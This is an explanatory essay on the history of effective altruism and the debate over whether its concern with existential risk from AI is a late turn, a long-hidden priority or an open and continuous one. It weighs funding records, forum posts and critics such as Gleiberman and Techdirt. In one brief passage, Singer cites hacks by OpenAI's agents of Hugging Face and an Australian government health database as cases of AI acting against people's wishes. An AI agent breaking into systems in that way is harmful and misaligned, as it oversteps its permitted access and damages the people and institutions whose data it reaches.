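# Effective altruism and AI risk: how the movement's priorities changed and the dispute over whether its concern is new

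## Effective altruism and what it could mean to call its AI concern new

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Defining effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, defines it as research into how to do as much good as possible with given resources, together with acting on the results. He takes "good" to mean, at least provisionally, well-being, with everyone's counted impartially. The definition does not specify which problems to work on. Effective altruists call the broad problems they put money or work into "cause areas". The best known are global health, farm animals and the prevention of catastrophes, including any that advanced AI might cause.

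An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In this dispute, AI risk means existential risk from advanced AI, not other harms from AI such as lost jobs or fraud. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The field includes many people who are not effective altruists, and many effective altruists have never worked on AI.

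The movement's interest in AI became an issue in national politics in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had issued loud warnings about AI, President Trump had rejected an international slowdown, and officials in his administration were attacking effective altruism by name. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attribute the choice of target to the many effective altruists who had gone to work at the leading AI companies, often on safety. They also suggest that opponents of regulation hoped to discredit a much more widely held worry before it led to legislation, and they cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. After these attacks, the movement's history could be used for or against it, because a sudden or hidden turn to AI would look worse than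 a concern that effective altruists had voiced openly all along.

### How the organisations arose

The movement's moral argument is older than its organisations. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins a suit, and that people in rich countries have much the same duty to distant strangers dying of poverty. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, a reference article on the movement's main discussion site, arguments like Singer's inspired one of the early organisations, Giving What We Can, and still appear often in the movement's outreach.

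GiveWell, which evaluates charities, came earlier and had a different origin. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. They found little public information on whether charities' programmes worked, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they had. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on the question full time.

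Toby Ord came to effective altruism through philosophy. When he was an undergraduate, people often told him that if he believed his own arguments, he should give all his money to people starving in Africa, and he gradually came to think this was sensible. He calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In November 2009, Ord, Bernadette Young and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *Our history* records that after a year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million in total. Membership has since passed 10,000. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then applied the same thinking to careers. In 2011, after a lecture that led several listeners to change their plans, they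 started 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years).

In *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014), MacAskill recounts that by August 2011 the two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed to incorporate as a charity and choose a name for it. People who took this calculating approach to doing good had no common name for themselves beyond the jocular "super-hardcore do-gooder". Candidates for the charity's name included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network. On 5 December 2011 about seventeen people voted, and Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill and his colleagues intended the centre to be a legal entity with no public presence, and he thought the phrase was too abstract to catch on. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?*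 listed eight possible names for the movement, and he was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he noted that the community had settled on effective altruism.

Commenters on MacAskill's post traced the phrase back to January 2003, when it appeared on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Several early writers on AI risk were transhumanists. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used "effective altruist" in 2007. Yudkowsky is the central figure of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct from it. Rationalists gather online at the site LessWrong and in person around the San Francisco Bay. He replied to the commenters that one use in 2007 hardly amounted to coining the term, and that people reinvent phrases all the time. That seems right,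 and the shared phrase is weak evidence of a common agenda. There is stronger evidence of a connection in another comment, which said that many people at the centre of effective altruism, including Ord, had read LessWrong.

The largest funder has a separate history. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were launching a foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for guidance. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes what followed. The two organisations set up GiveWell Labs to look for promising giving in any cause, and by 2013 it was exploring global catastrophic risks. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, having directed more than $4 billion by the middle of that year. Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, as GiveWell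 (2017) discloses. For most of its existence the funder worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Much of the funding attributed to "the movement" therefore comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz.

### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no membership roll. Giving What We Can keeps a list of people who have taken its pledge, but a person can sign and never meet another effective altruist, and many active members have not signed. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, notes that the movement also has no leader or spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it.

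Definitions of who belongs to effective altruism vary widely. The essay *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* includes anyone honestly trying to work out how to do the most good, and treats the question of who "counts" as moot. This broad definition can't be used to estimate the community's size. Rethink Priorities' *How many people are there in the EA community* instead grouped survey respondents by how involved they were, while acknowledging that people can give to effective charities without belonging to the community. It estimated that in 2019 there were 2,315 highly engaged people and between 4,700 and 10,000 in the community overall. In *EA Safety*, the critic Venkatesh Rao (2026) draws the boundary much more widely than the survey does, proposing an "EA formation" that includes everyone whose philosophy of action the movement's ideas have shaped, across philanthropy,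 rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry.

Whether effective altruism is now mostly about AI depends on whom the term covers. Its organisations differ, since 80,000 Hours puts most of its effort into AI and GiveWell works on global health. The claim that AI now dominates looks weak for donors. Coefficient Giving announced a very large sum for global health in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), though it called this a one-off surge and was rapidly expanding its AI work too. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Only surveys can show what people who call themselves effective altruists think. Rao's wide circle, by definition, includes many people who work on AI and might reject the label.

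AFP describes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who now distances himself from it. A critic who counts Amodei as part of the movement and a defender who doesn't could agree on every fact about him and still disagree about what effective altruism has done.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its scale, or importance (how many individuals the problem affects and how badly), its neglectedness (how little money or work it already attracts) and its tractability (how much further effort would achieve). Coefficient Giving (2025) illustrates these criteria with lead poisoning. Around a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, about as many as to tuberculosis or malaria. Philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding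 for either disease. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after a study found lead in turmeric and the food safety authority acted.

In the quantified version, each criterion becomes a ratio: the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, the percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the middle units and leaves good done per dollar. The last ratio measures neglectedness, because a million dollars increases a tiny field's resources by a much larger percentage than a crowded field's.

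The same reasoning can be used to compare work on AI risk with buying bed nets. Suppose some piece of work would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average across the possible outcomes. At $5,000 a life, saving 8,000 people with nets costs $40 million, so the extinction work is the better buy if it costs less than that.

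The cost of saving a life is the more certain of the two figures in this calculation. GiveWell (2021), in estimates last updated in November 2025, puts it at $5,500 for nets, averaged over its grants from 2022 to 2024, and at $3,500 to $4,500 for its three other top programmes. Those figures would move the threshold to between $28 million and $44 million. GiveWell expects a more recent $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. It calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", warns against taking them literally, and expects the cost to rise as donors use up the best opportunities. Still, if the cost were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the threshold would only shift to about $13 million or $120 million.

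Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an event that has never happened. If $40 million reduced the probability by one in 100,000, each expected life saved would cost $500, a tenth of the price with nets. If it reduced the probability by one in a billion, each would cost $5 million, a thousand times the price with nets. If the work backfired, say by speeding up the technology it was supposed to make safe, it would increase the expected number of deaths. Honest people can hold any of these estimates, and their ranking of causes depends almost entirely on which one they hold.

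Coefficient Giving concedes much of this. For goals such as reducing the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a hostile essay, treats the contrast with the movement's strict standards of evidence for malaria charities as a scandal. Karnofsky had given the funder's answer in 2016, when he wrote that it was open to backing work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. That policy is sound for a funder that can estimate the expected value, but it doesn't provide a way to make the estimate.

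So far the calculation has counted only people now alive. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. On that view, the loss from extinction also includes everyone who would have lived later. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, by what he called a conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses a hundred trillion possible lives. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should care more about the safety of technological progress than about its speed. If we count just one second's worth of those lives in the pessimistic case, where $40 million buys a reduction of one in a billion, the expected gain is 100,000 lives at $400 each. The work then looks more than ten times better than nets, rather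 than a thousand times worse.

Counting future people can thus make AI work seem worthwhile on almost any estimate of its effect, however small. Critics distrust the method because it seems to justify any sacrifice in the present. But someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause extinction within a few decades, and that money can reduce the chance, can justify the work by counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Longtermism and worry about AI are separate ideas, so showing when one began does not show when the other did.

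### Four meanings of "new"

When people argue over whether the movement's concern with AI is new, they may be asking any of four things.

- How old is the idea that advanced AI could end humanity or ruin its future? Published writings settle this, and some of them predate every organisation described above.
- Did the people who founded the movement hold the idea at the time? Their posts, theses and letters bear on this, though the answer may differ between the finance workers at GiveWell and the philosophers in Oxford.
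- What did the movement tell outsiders? The evidence lies in introductory books, talks and websites, set against what members were discussing among themselves.
- How much of the movement's money and how many of its people went to AI? Grant records and surveys give the figures, year by year.

Whether the concern is new depends on whether the question is about belief, spending or public knowledge. A founder could have worried about AI in 2005 without spending any money on it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, dates its own support for AI safety to 2015, twelve years after Bostrom's paper, so its spending was new even though the idea was older. A belief posted on a public forum was openly available, but still unknown to a donor who had only read about bed nets.

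There are three competing accounts of the movement's history. On the change view, it began with poverty and later turned to AI. On the concealment view, AI and the far future were central from the start, but leading members kept them in the background when addressing the public. On the continuity view, concern about AI was present and open from the start and gained weight as evidence came in. All three are compatible with a rising share of money and people going to AI. The change view differs from the other two on what the founders first cared about. The concealment and continuity views differ more narrowly, on what newcomers drawn by charitable work such as providing bed nets would have heard about AI.

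## The view that the movement turned from global poverty to AI

The view that the movement changed is the one newspaper readers are most likely to encounter. During the administration's attacks of September 2026, Scribner (2026) wrote in Axios, in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, that the movement took off in the 2010s with a focus on causes like malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and that AI safety became a major focus for parts of it "more recently". Nolan and Forlini likewise trace the movement to the 2009 giving pledge and link it now to fears of extinction. A month later an insider, Olvera (2026), complained in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that a movement that had funded bed nets was now famous for saying AI will kill us all, though many of its members don't believe it.

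Scribner's version, at least, isn't independent of the people who hold the view that the movement changed. Its account of the 2010s links to *The sad decline of effective altruism* (2026), an essay by a disillusioned early member.

### What the early groups asked people to do

That essay is more useful as a first-hand account. Its author came across Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, when it was a Facebook group with an unfinished website, and was among the first to pledge 10% of income to charities helping the world's poorest people. In the mid-2010s, the author helped run a university group that focused mainly on global poverty. Many of its members were vegetarian or trying to eat less meat, which the author attributes largely to Peter Singer's influence.

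34th Street (2026) similarly describes the earliest organisations, whose members debated the relative merits of deworming, malaria nets and surgery for trachoma, an infection that blinds people. The movement attracted people willing to live on very little. The philosopher Brian Berkey, who later helped to establish it in academia, spent much of college eating cheap ramen and shaving as rarely as he could to save money for strangers.

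The movement therefore asked early recruits to give a tenth of their income to a health charity whose results had been measured. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that the economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were using randomised controlled trials to test anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism existed, and that the movement's early charity evaluators relied heavily on their findings. In such a trial, researchers might choose at random which villages get free bed nets first. The two groups of villages should then start out much alike, so if fewer children die in the villages with nets, the nets are the likely reason. Donors then have evidence beyond the charity's own claims.

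Quillette's essay of December 2023, the fullest statement of the view that the movement changed, describes how strictly GiveWell chose charities. GiveWell's 37 research staff worked about 50,000 hours a year and recommended only four top charities, all in global health. GiveWell acknowledged that criteria this strict might exclude some highly effective organisations.

### Why work on AI looks like a break

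Nobody can run such a trial on AI risk, because there is only one world and so no untreated group to compare it with. Funders have to rely on argument and expert opinion. The Quillette essay cites a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate was a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and so go extinct or permanently lose power. The essayist clearly thinks GiveWell would not recommend a charity on the strength of an expert survey, and GiveWell's criteria support this view.

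The essay also argues that funders of AI safety are hard to hold accountable. If a malaria net programme fails, somebody can notice that deaths haven't fallen. People who fund AI safety have few measures of success or failure, so they can go on believing that their work is the most important in history even if it achieves nothing. Holden Karnofsky acknowledged much of this in his 2016 defence of funding long shots, where he described Coefficient Giving's principles as "very different" from those behind GiveWell. He also warned that close relationships among people focused on one cause greatly raised the risk that they would not weigh the evidence objectively.

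The philosopher David Thorstad came to a similar view while working among effective altruists at Oxford. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he told the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert that the work on poverty and global health had impressed him, but that he saw the turn to longtermism as a move towards something with less impact and less evidence behind it.

The Quillette essay also quotes an argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker. If ten things can happen tomorrow, each with ten possible consequences, and each of those with ten more, there are a thousand possible paths, and we should have almost no confidence in any one of them. This argument works well against detailed stories about the distant future, but less well against a broad outcome such as humans losing control of AI, because many different paths could lead there. Similarly, a doctor can say that smoking makes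 an early death more likely without being able to predict how a particular smoker will die.

The argument from standards of evidence shows that grants for bed nets and grants for AI safety rest on very different support, but it is harder to say that the movement abandoned a standard. GiveWell kept its own, and even *The sad decline of effective altruism* describes it as being as rigorous as ever. Much of the change came from organisations with different rules that grew alongside GiveWell.

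The founding idea also combined two aims that could conflict. GiveWell concedes that the search for strong evidence "can be in tension with maximizing impact". A recruit who joined because the trials were convincing would see AI work as a break, but one who joined to do the most good, and thought of trials as the best tool for one class of problem, could see it as the same aim applied to problems that trials can't address. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott lend some support to the second view. They compared how effective altruists rank and measure in tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their philanthropy.

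Some of the case about AI risk has become less speculative since the Quillette essay appeared. Peter Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), recalls that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI might not do as people wished, and points to the recent hacks of the company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database by OpenAI's agents. Those incidents are direct evidence that AI systems can act against people's wishes, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any particular grant makes a catastrophe less likely, which was always harder to measure.

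### The argument over "EA 1.0" and "EA 2.0"

Members had already argued about the change among themselves. In 2022, amid the publicity for William MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, someone who had been loosely involved for over a decade posted a chart on the movement's main forum comparing "EA 1.0", which ran from 2011 to 2021, with "EA 2.0", which began in 2022. According to the chart, the movement's public focus had shifted from global health and malaria nets to existential risk and AI. It also described a move from claims that people could demonstrate with confidence to speculative theory, from people alive today to future people, and from frugality to lavish spending. The most involved members, who used to hold ordinary jobs and mix with outsiders, were now said to work for the movement's organisations and socialise with each other.

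One reader called the chart far too binary, arguing that effective altruism had long been a "big tent" and that nobody should describe the whole movement by the features of one part. Another replied that this was a request for more careful wording and that the trend still held. A person involved since 2013 disputed the trend itself, saying that newcomers then had learned about global catastrophic risk as an obvious part of the movement, and that nearly all the early global health organisations still existed, probably with more money than before. Someone replied that the shares of funding had still changed, with global health falling, by one count, from nearly all of the money in 2012 to 54% in 2022.

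A student organiser suggested instead that two groups were becoming more distinct. I think this is the best explanation in the exchange of why both sides had real examples, since the bed-net donors hadn't gone away and a second group with different interests had become much more visible.

The dates are the weakest part of the chart. Thorstad puts the turn to longtermism at around 2020 to 2022, with a further turn to AI in 2024 and 2025. *The sad decline of effective altruism* says longtermism came into fashion around 2018. The journalist Dylan Matthews was already criticising the movement's preoccupation with AI in 2015, and according to the Quillette essay, Elon Musk sat on an AI panel at the movement's conference that year. If the movement had changed course abruptly, observers would probably agree more closely on the date. Their accounts fit a gradual drift that different people noticed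 at different times better than a break in 2022.

### Whether priorities moved, and whether that was a loss

The claim that the movement's priorities changed can be true whether or not the change was a mistake. MacAskill largely accepted the claim in 2022, when he told an interviewer that the movement had "absolutely evolved" and that he had shifted in a more longtermist direction. When Pinker later criticised the emphasis on AI, MacAskill replied that most of the money still went to global health and development, and that he split his own donations across causes. These statements are compatible, because a cause can keep the largest share of the money while that share shrinks, and it can lose people's attention faster than their donations.

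The Quillette essay also quotes a New Yorker profile in which long-standing members said AI had never given them the "gut punch" that global poverty did, though they would usually trust clever colleagues who disagreed. If many members deferred in this way, the movement's priorities could have changed without most of them working through the argument.

Not everyone who thinks the movement's priorities changed regrets it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher AFP interviewed for the report on eNCA, found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause, but now thinks he was wrong. Singer presents AI as one cause among several and expresses no sense of betrayal.

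*The sad decline of effective altruism* is written from a sense of betrayal. It says the movement began from the premise that every life has equal value wherever a person lives, then became a way of feeling superior to other people, with a $20 million abbey as a conference venue and less and less interest in the poor. The Quillette essay makes a related complaint, that diverting money and attention from global health will leave many lives poorer, sicker and shorter. It describes the movement's "bed-nets phase" as its finest hour, borrowing the phrase from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, who told the New Yorker that he had never had one.

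A commenter under *The AI people have been right a lot* argues that governments and companies might well have handled AI in much the same way without the movement's help, in which case malaria nets and campaigns to free hens from cages would have done more good. Effective altruists should take this kind of argument seriously, since they judge their own work by what would have happened otherwise, though it is about as hard to check as the claims it opposes.

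The philosopher Alice Crary accepts that the movement changed, but she also objects to its earlier form. Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, lists four concerns, and only the last is about the lost focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering. The other three also apply to the early programme: randomised trials don't guarantee that aid will work in real life, effective altruists neglect political movements that try to change harmful social structures, and by rarely recommending social change they reinforce the status quo. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), she had already opposed the movement as a programme for charitable giving.

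Crary fears that longtermism could make preventing extinction seem important enough to justify almost any means. She adds that longtermists' funders are rushing to build the systems they call dangerous. She describes the movement's early concern with poverty and animals as a "public focus", which leaves open what its leaders cared about in private.

### The founders' older interest in extinction

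If several founders already worried about human extinction, it is misleading to say the movement discovered the subject later. *The sad decline of effective altruism* concedes much of this. The philosopher Derek Parfit was writing about extinction and future generations in 1984, and Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002. Bostrom's institute at Oxford held yearly conferences on global catastrophic risks from 2008 to 2010, while Giving What We Can was starting up in the same city. In the forum exchange, a newcomer quoted a remark, apparently from 2012, that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members who answered a survey intended to give to reducing existential risk.

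A defender of the change view can accept all of this and still say that the movement's priority changed, because a movement's priority is what its organisations ask people to do and what they fund. The founders' other interests may not affect either for years. Their interest in AI was still relevant to the movement's aims, though, since some of them thought that work on AI might save more lives than work on poverty.

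The most direct evidence against the change view would be introductory talks, websites or pledge forms from 2009 to 2012 that asked newcomers to support work on AI. Accounts showing that the early organisations spent as much on such work as on health would also count against it, as would early surveys in which members ranked extinction near the top. The 34% figure is some evidence of this kind, although it covers only intentions in a single organisation. Old essays by Bostrom would matter much less unless recruits were reading them when they joined.

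The argument from standards of evidence has to be tested separately. If the founders were already writing in 2009 that a project with a small chance of success but a high expected value could be better than a proven charity, then trials were never the movement's general standard, only the one it applied to health. And if the founders already ranked extinction first but taught newcomers about bed nets because nets were easier to explain, the recruits would be remembering accurately what they were taught, but the view that the movement changed would still be wrong about the people who recruited them.

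## The view that AI was central from the start and kept in the background

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, makes the most detailed case that recruiters talked about bed nets while caring more about extinction. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argues that existential risk and AI safety were on the founders' agenda from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight", while the public heard about poverty. On this account, the apparent turn to AI around 2016 or 2017 was only the movement's leaders beginning to endorse the cause more openly.

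### Gleiberman's material and what she infers from it

Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in. She gathered more than 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them, most dating from 2006 to 2022. About a quarter come from three discussion sites: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. The others include talks, tax forms, grant announcements, the personal sites of about 90 leaders and prominent members, and archived versions of organisations' web pages. She didn't interview members, because she expected them to speak less frankly to a researcher than to each other.

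From this material, Gleiberman distinguishes "public-facing" effective altruism from "core" effective altruism. The first appears in popular books, talks and the press, and deals with poverty and, less often, farm animals. The second is what leaders and the most involved members discuss among themselves, and it deals with AI, existential risk and the far future. Both use the same words, but with different meanings. Newcomers take impartiality to mean that people count equally wherever they live, while in the core it means that they count equally whenever they live, as longtermists hold. "Evidence and reason" suggests randomised trials to newcomers, but in the core it can mean expected-value estimates that start from subjective guesses. Gleiberman calls such phrases "glittering generalities", a term used in a 1939 study of propaganda for words that win approval before anyone looks closely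 at what the speaker means.

In her view, the shared vocabulary also moves people from one kind of effective altruism to the other. Someone who has agreed that distance doesn't matter morally will find it easier to agree that time doesn't either, and can come to share the concern about AI by small steps. She connects this with the "funnel" that the Centre for Effective Altruism described in 2018, a marketing model in which a wide audience narrows to followers, then participants, then contributors, and finally a small core. She concludes that the founders and core leaders saw work on poverty as "merely a first step in converting new recruits".

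In a companion paper in *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) goes further and calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Even so, she writes in the first paper that she has "no doubt" about the sincerity of everyone working in the movement, including those who put the far future first. She accepts that leaders believed in their aims, and her accusation concerns how they presented them.

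Gleiberman's use of the word "core" risks making her argument circular. She allows that some deeply involved members still put poverty first, but she also uses "core EA" to mean the AI agenda itself, and writes that effective altruism is essentially what its creators and leading organisations say it is. If the core consists of people who hold the AI agenda, then the core holds that agenda by definition. Her sample also favours posts by leaders and posts about recruitment and image. That makes sense for a study of communication, but she doesn't report how many posts advised openness. The paper can therefore show that some prominent people wanted AI kept out of view, but not how common that wish was.

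The double meanings may not have been planned either. People who share the aim of doing the most good choose different causes depending on whether they think anyone can influence the far future, so the phrase would have meant different things to different members anyway.

### From ambiguity to "bait-and-switch"

In April 2024 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", made a much harsher version of this argument for a general audience in Techdirt. Her article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, reprints many of Gleiberman's quotations and concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. It adds that the same method helped them get rich. Gleiberman's paper on ambiguity doesn't go that far. The article omits what Gleiberman says about sincerity, as well as a member she quotes who came for GiveWell's top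 charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk and "never felt duped".

Some of the article's quotations leave out important context. In November 2012 William MacAskill wrote that *if* you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it dwarfs alleviating poverty. The article includes the condition when it first quotes him but drops it in the conclusion, so a remark about what follows from an argument reads like a confession. The article also quotes a line about getting "a few people all the way through the funnel" as proof that leaders wanted to move people from poverty to AI. In the longer extract that Gleiberman prints, the funnel leads to "high-impact careers". By then that often meant careers in AI, but the passage doesn't mention AI.

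### What members advised each other to say

Whether the old documents show deception depends on what the speakers wanted people to believe. A recruiter who says the movement is about malaria nets while knowing that its leaders mostly want to work on AI deceives the listener. So does one who says nothing about AI and counts on the listener not to ask. A recruiter who starts with nets because they are easy to understand, and brings up AI as soon as someone wants to know more, is leading with the easiest case, as teachers do. And if some leaders favour nets and others favour AI work, outsiders will hear different things from different people even if nobody is hiding anything.

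The most damaging document is a 2011 exchange on the forum Felicifia. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers, the group that became 80,000 Hours, always talked about "lives saved". A user called "utilitymonster", who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was "exactly the right thing" to do. The user said the group should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity arose. Gleiberman won't name the writer, but she points out that Toby Ord, MacAskill and others who used the forum never questioned the claim to be a leader.

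This advice to hold something back came from a person with some standing and is the strongest evidence in either article of deception by silence, but it is one person's opinion. Techdirt omits the same writer's guess that only 10% to 15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was interested in existential risk. That guess suggests that most members' real cause was poverty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was blunter, writing in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot", meaning existential risk. In 2015 he argued that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was "immediately comprehensible as Good". These remarks show that he valued the poverty work as publicity. But Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works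 on AI risk, and did not help found GiveWell, Giving What We Can or the Centre for Effective Altruism. His hopes for the movement are therefore weak evidence of why other people started it.

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among effective altruists, wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI charities like himself agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". They worried that AI would make the movement look weird and put off recruits. Being "kind of quiet" goes further than choosing an easy first example, but it is well short of a plan to deny anything.

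Others were undecided or disagreed. In 2014 Peter Hurford, later known as Peter Wildeford, published notes from a conversation about marketing with Michael Bitton, a communications specialist. The notes list subjects that might repel newcomers, including cryonics, insect suffering and artificial general intelligence. Gleiberman's extract leaves out a sentence, which Techdirt prints, saying that Bitton was unsure whether this was a reason to play those subjects down. The full notes therefore describe a problem without settling on concealment as the answer. In 2016 Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, doubted Yudkowsky's view that bed nets should be the movement's public face. He suggested talking more about moderately strange subjects, such as biosecurity.

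By 2017 members were publicly condemning the practice. The blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name whichever cause they really thought best, and complained that people who gave only to MIRI had written introductions full of poverty examples. If Brennan was right, those introductions are good evidence of deception by silence, since readers would assume that the writers gave to the kind of charity they praised. The complaint is also evidence that members disagreed about the practice, and it came during a wider quarrel over honesty. Constantin (2017), in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, wanted to hold the movement to a high standard because it claims to improve the world through empirical research and explicit reasoning. That seems fair. Nobody is surprised when an advertiser leaves out the odd parts of a product, but MacAskill told an interviewer in 2018, "We don't want to trick or manipulate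 people."

Several people who joined in these years felt misled, or saw why others would. An anonymous former employee of one of the movement's organisations wrote in 2017 that they had heard people say, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to attract newcomers. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the leading members thought, and learned that most of them considered the far future the most promising area. He agreed with their reasoning, but the gap between their views and the public material made him uneasy. In 2018 he compared the situation, with "some exaggeration", to "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, who had organised local groups, recalled in 2020 that his 80,000 Hours career coach had seemed to have "a hidden agenda" to push him towards AI. These accounts are stronger evidence of what newcomers experienced than of what anyone intended.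 Kulveit also remembered that the public material of 2016 did mention AI, but in much less prominent places.

The charge that leaders misled donors has much less support than the charge that they misled recruits. Jonas Vollmer, whose organisation Raising for Effective Giving collected donations, said in 2018 that it prioritised the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Although that sounds cynical, a donor to a poverty charity has lost nothing if the charity gets the money. Neither Gleiberman's paper on ambiguity nor Techdirt cites a case in which money given for bed nets went to AI.

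### What the public could read and hear

In 2011 the Giving What We Can pledge committed members' donations to whichever organisations could best use them "to fight poverty in developing countries". Nick Beckstead, who helped start the group's first American chapter in 2010, spoke to the press about poverty while his own academic work was on existential risk. Gleiberman treats this contrast as evidence for the view. But Beckstead was speaking for a group whose pledge named only poverty, and a person can honestly promote one cause while studying another.

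80,000 Hours had a wider remit. Gleiberman's sources include a page from its website, archived in May 2012, that presented the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, under the heading "Causes". From 2016, AI and other existential risks consistently topped the organisation's public list of the world's most pressing problems. Any effort to keep its interest in AI in the background was therefore incomplete in 2012 and had ended by 2016.

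Far more people knew the movement through MacAskill, who wrote regularly for the news site Quartz between 2013 and 2015, gave a TEDx talk and appeared in public debates. In a 2015 debate, his opponent Giles Fraser called him "a saint" before criticising him. Effective altruists earned this kind of trust through their work on poverty, and might have found it harder to earn through work on superintelligent machines.

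Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, one of two books that introduced the movement to general readers in 2015, is mostly about giving, but its final chapter discusses Bostrom's argument about existential risk and MIRI's case for making AI friendly. Singer presents these as the outer edge of a philosophical conversation and tells readers who find the direction strange to "never mind". According to Gleiberman, Singer apparently thought in 2013 that his younger colleagues regarded AI as a thought experiment rather than a cause to support. If so, the small space he gave AI reflects what he believed, and his book, which discusses the subject openly, is evidence of disagreement among leaders, or at least of a misunderstanding.

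MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* fits Gleiberman's account more closely. It became the movement's most popular introduction, and in 2022 MacAskill described it as "all about" improving the lives of the extremely poor. By 2015 he had been writing favourably about existential risk on forums for several years, so at the very least the book leads with the cause that is easiest to argue for. Calling it deceptive would require evidence that he already considered extinction a higher priority than poverty when he wrote it. He has said that longtermism did not appeal to him at first and that it took him a long time to be persuaded.

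GiveWell's view of evidence was also more complicated than its public reputation for relying on proof suggested. At a board meeting in January 2013, Holden Karnofsky said he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only path to doing the most good, and that GiveWell had its reasons for starting with proven programmes. His remarks undercut the idea that GiveWell's founders later dropped a principle of funding only what trials support, but they are not evidence of a hidden interest in AI.

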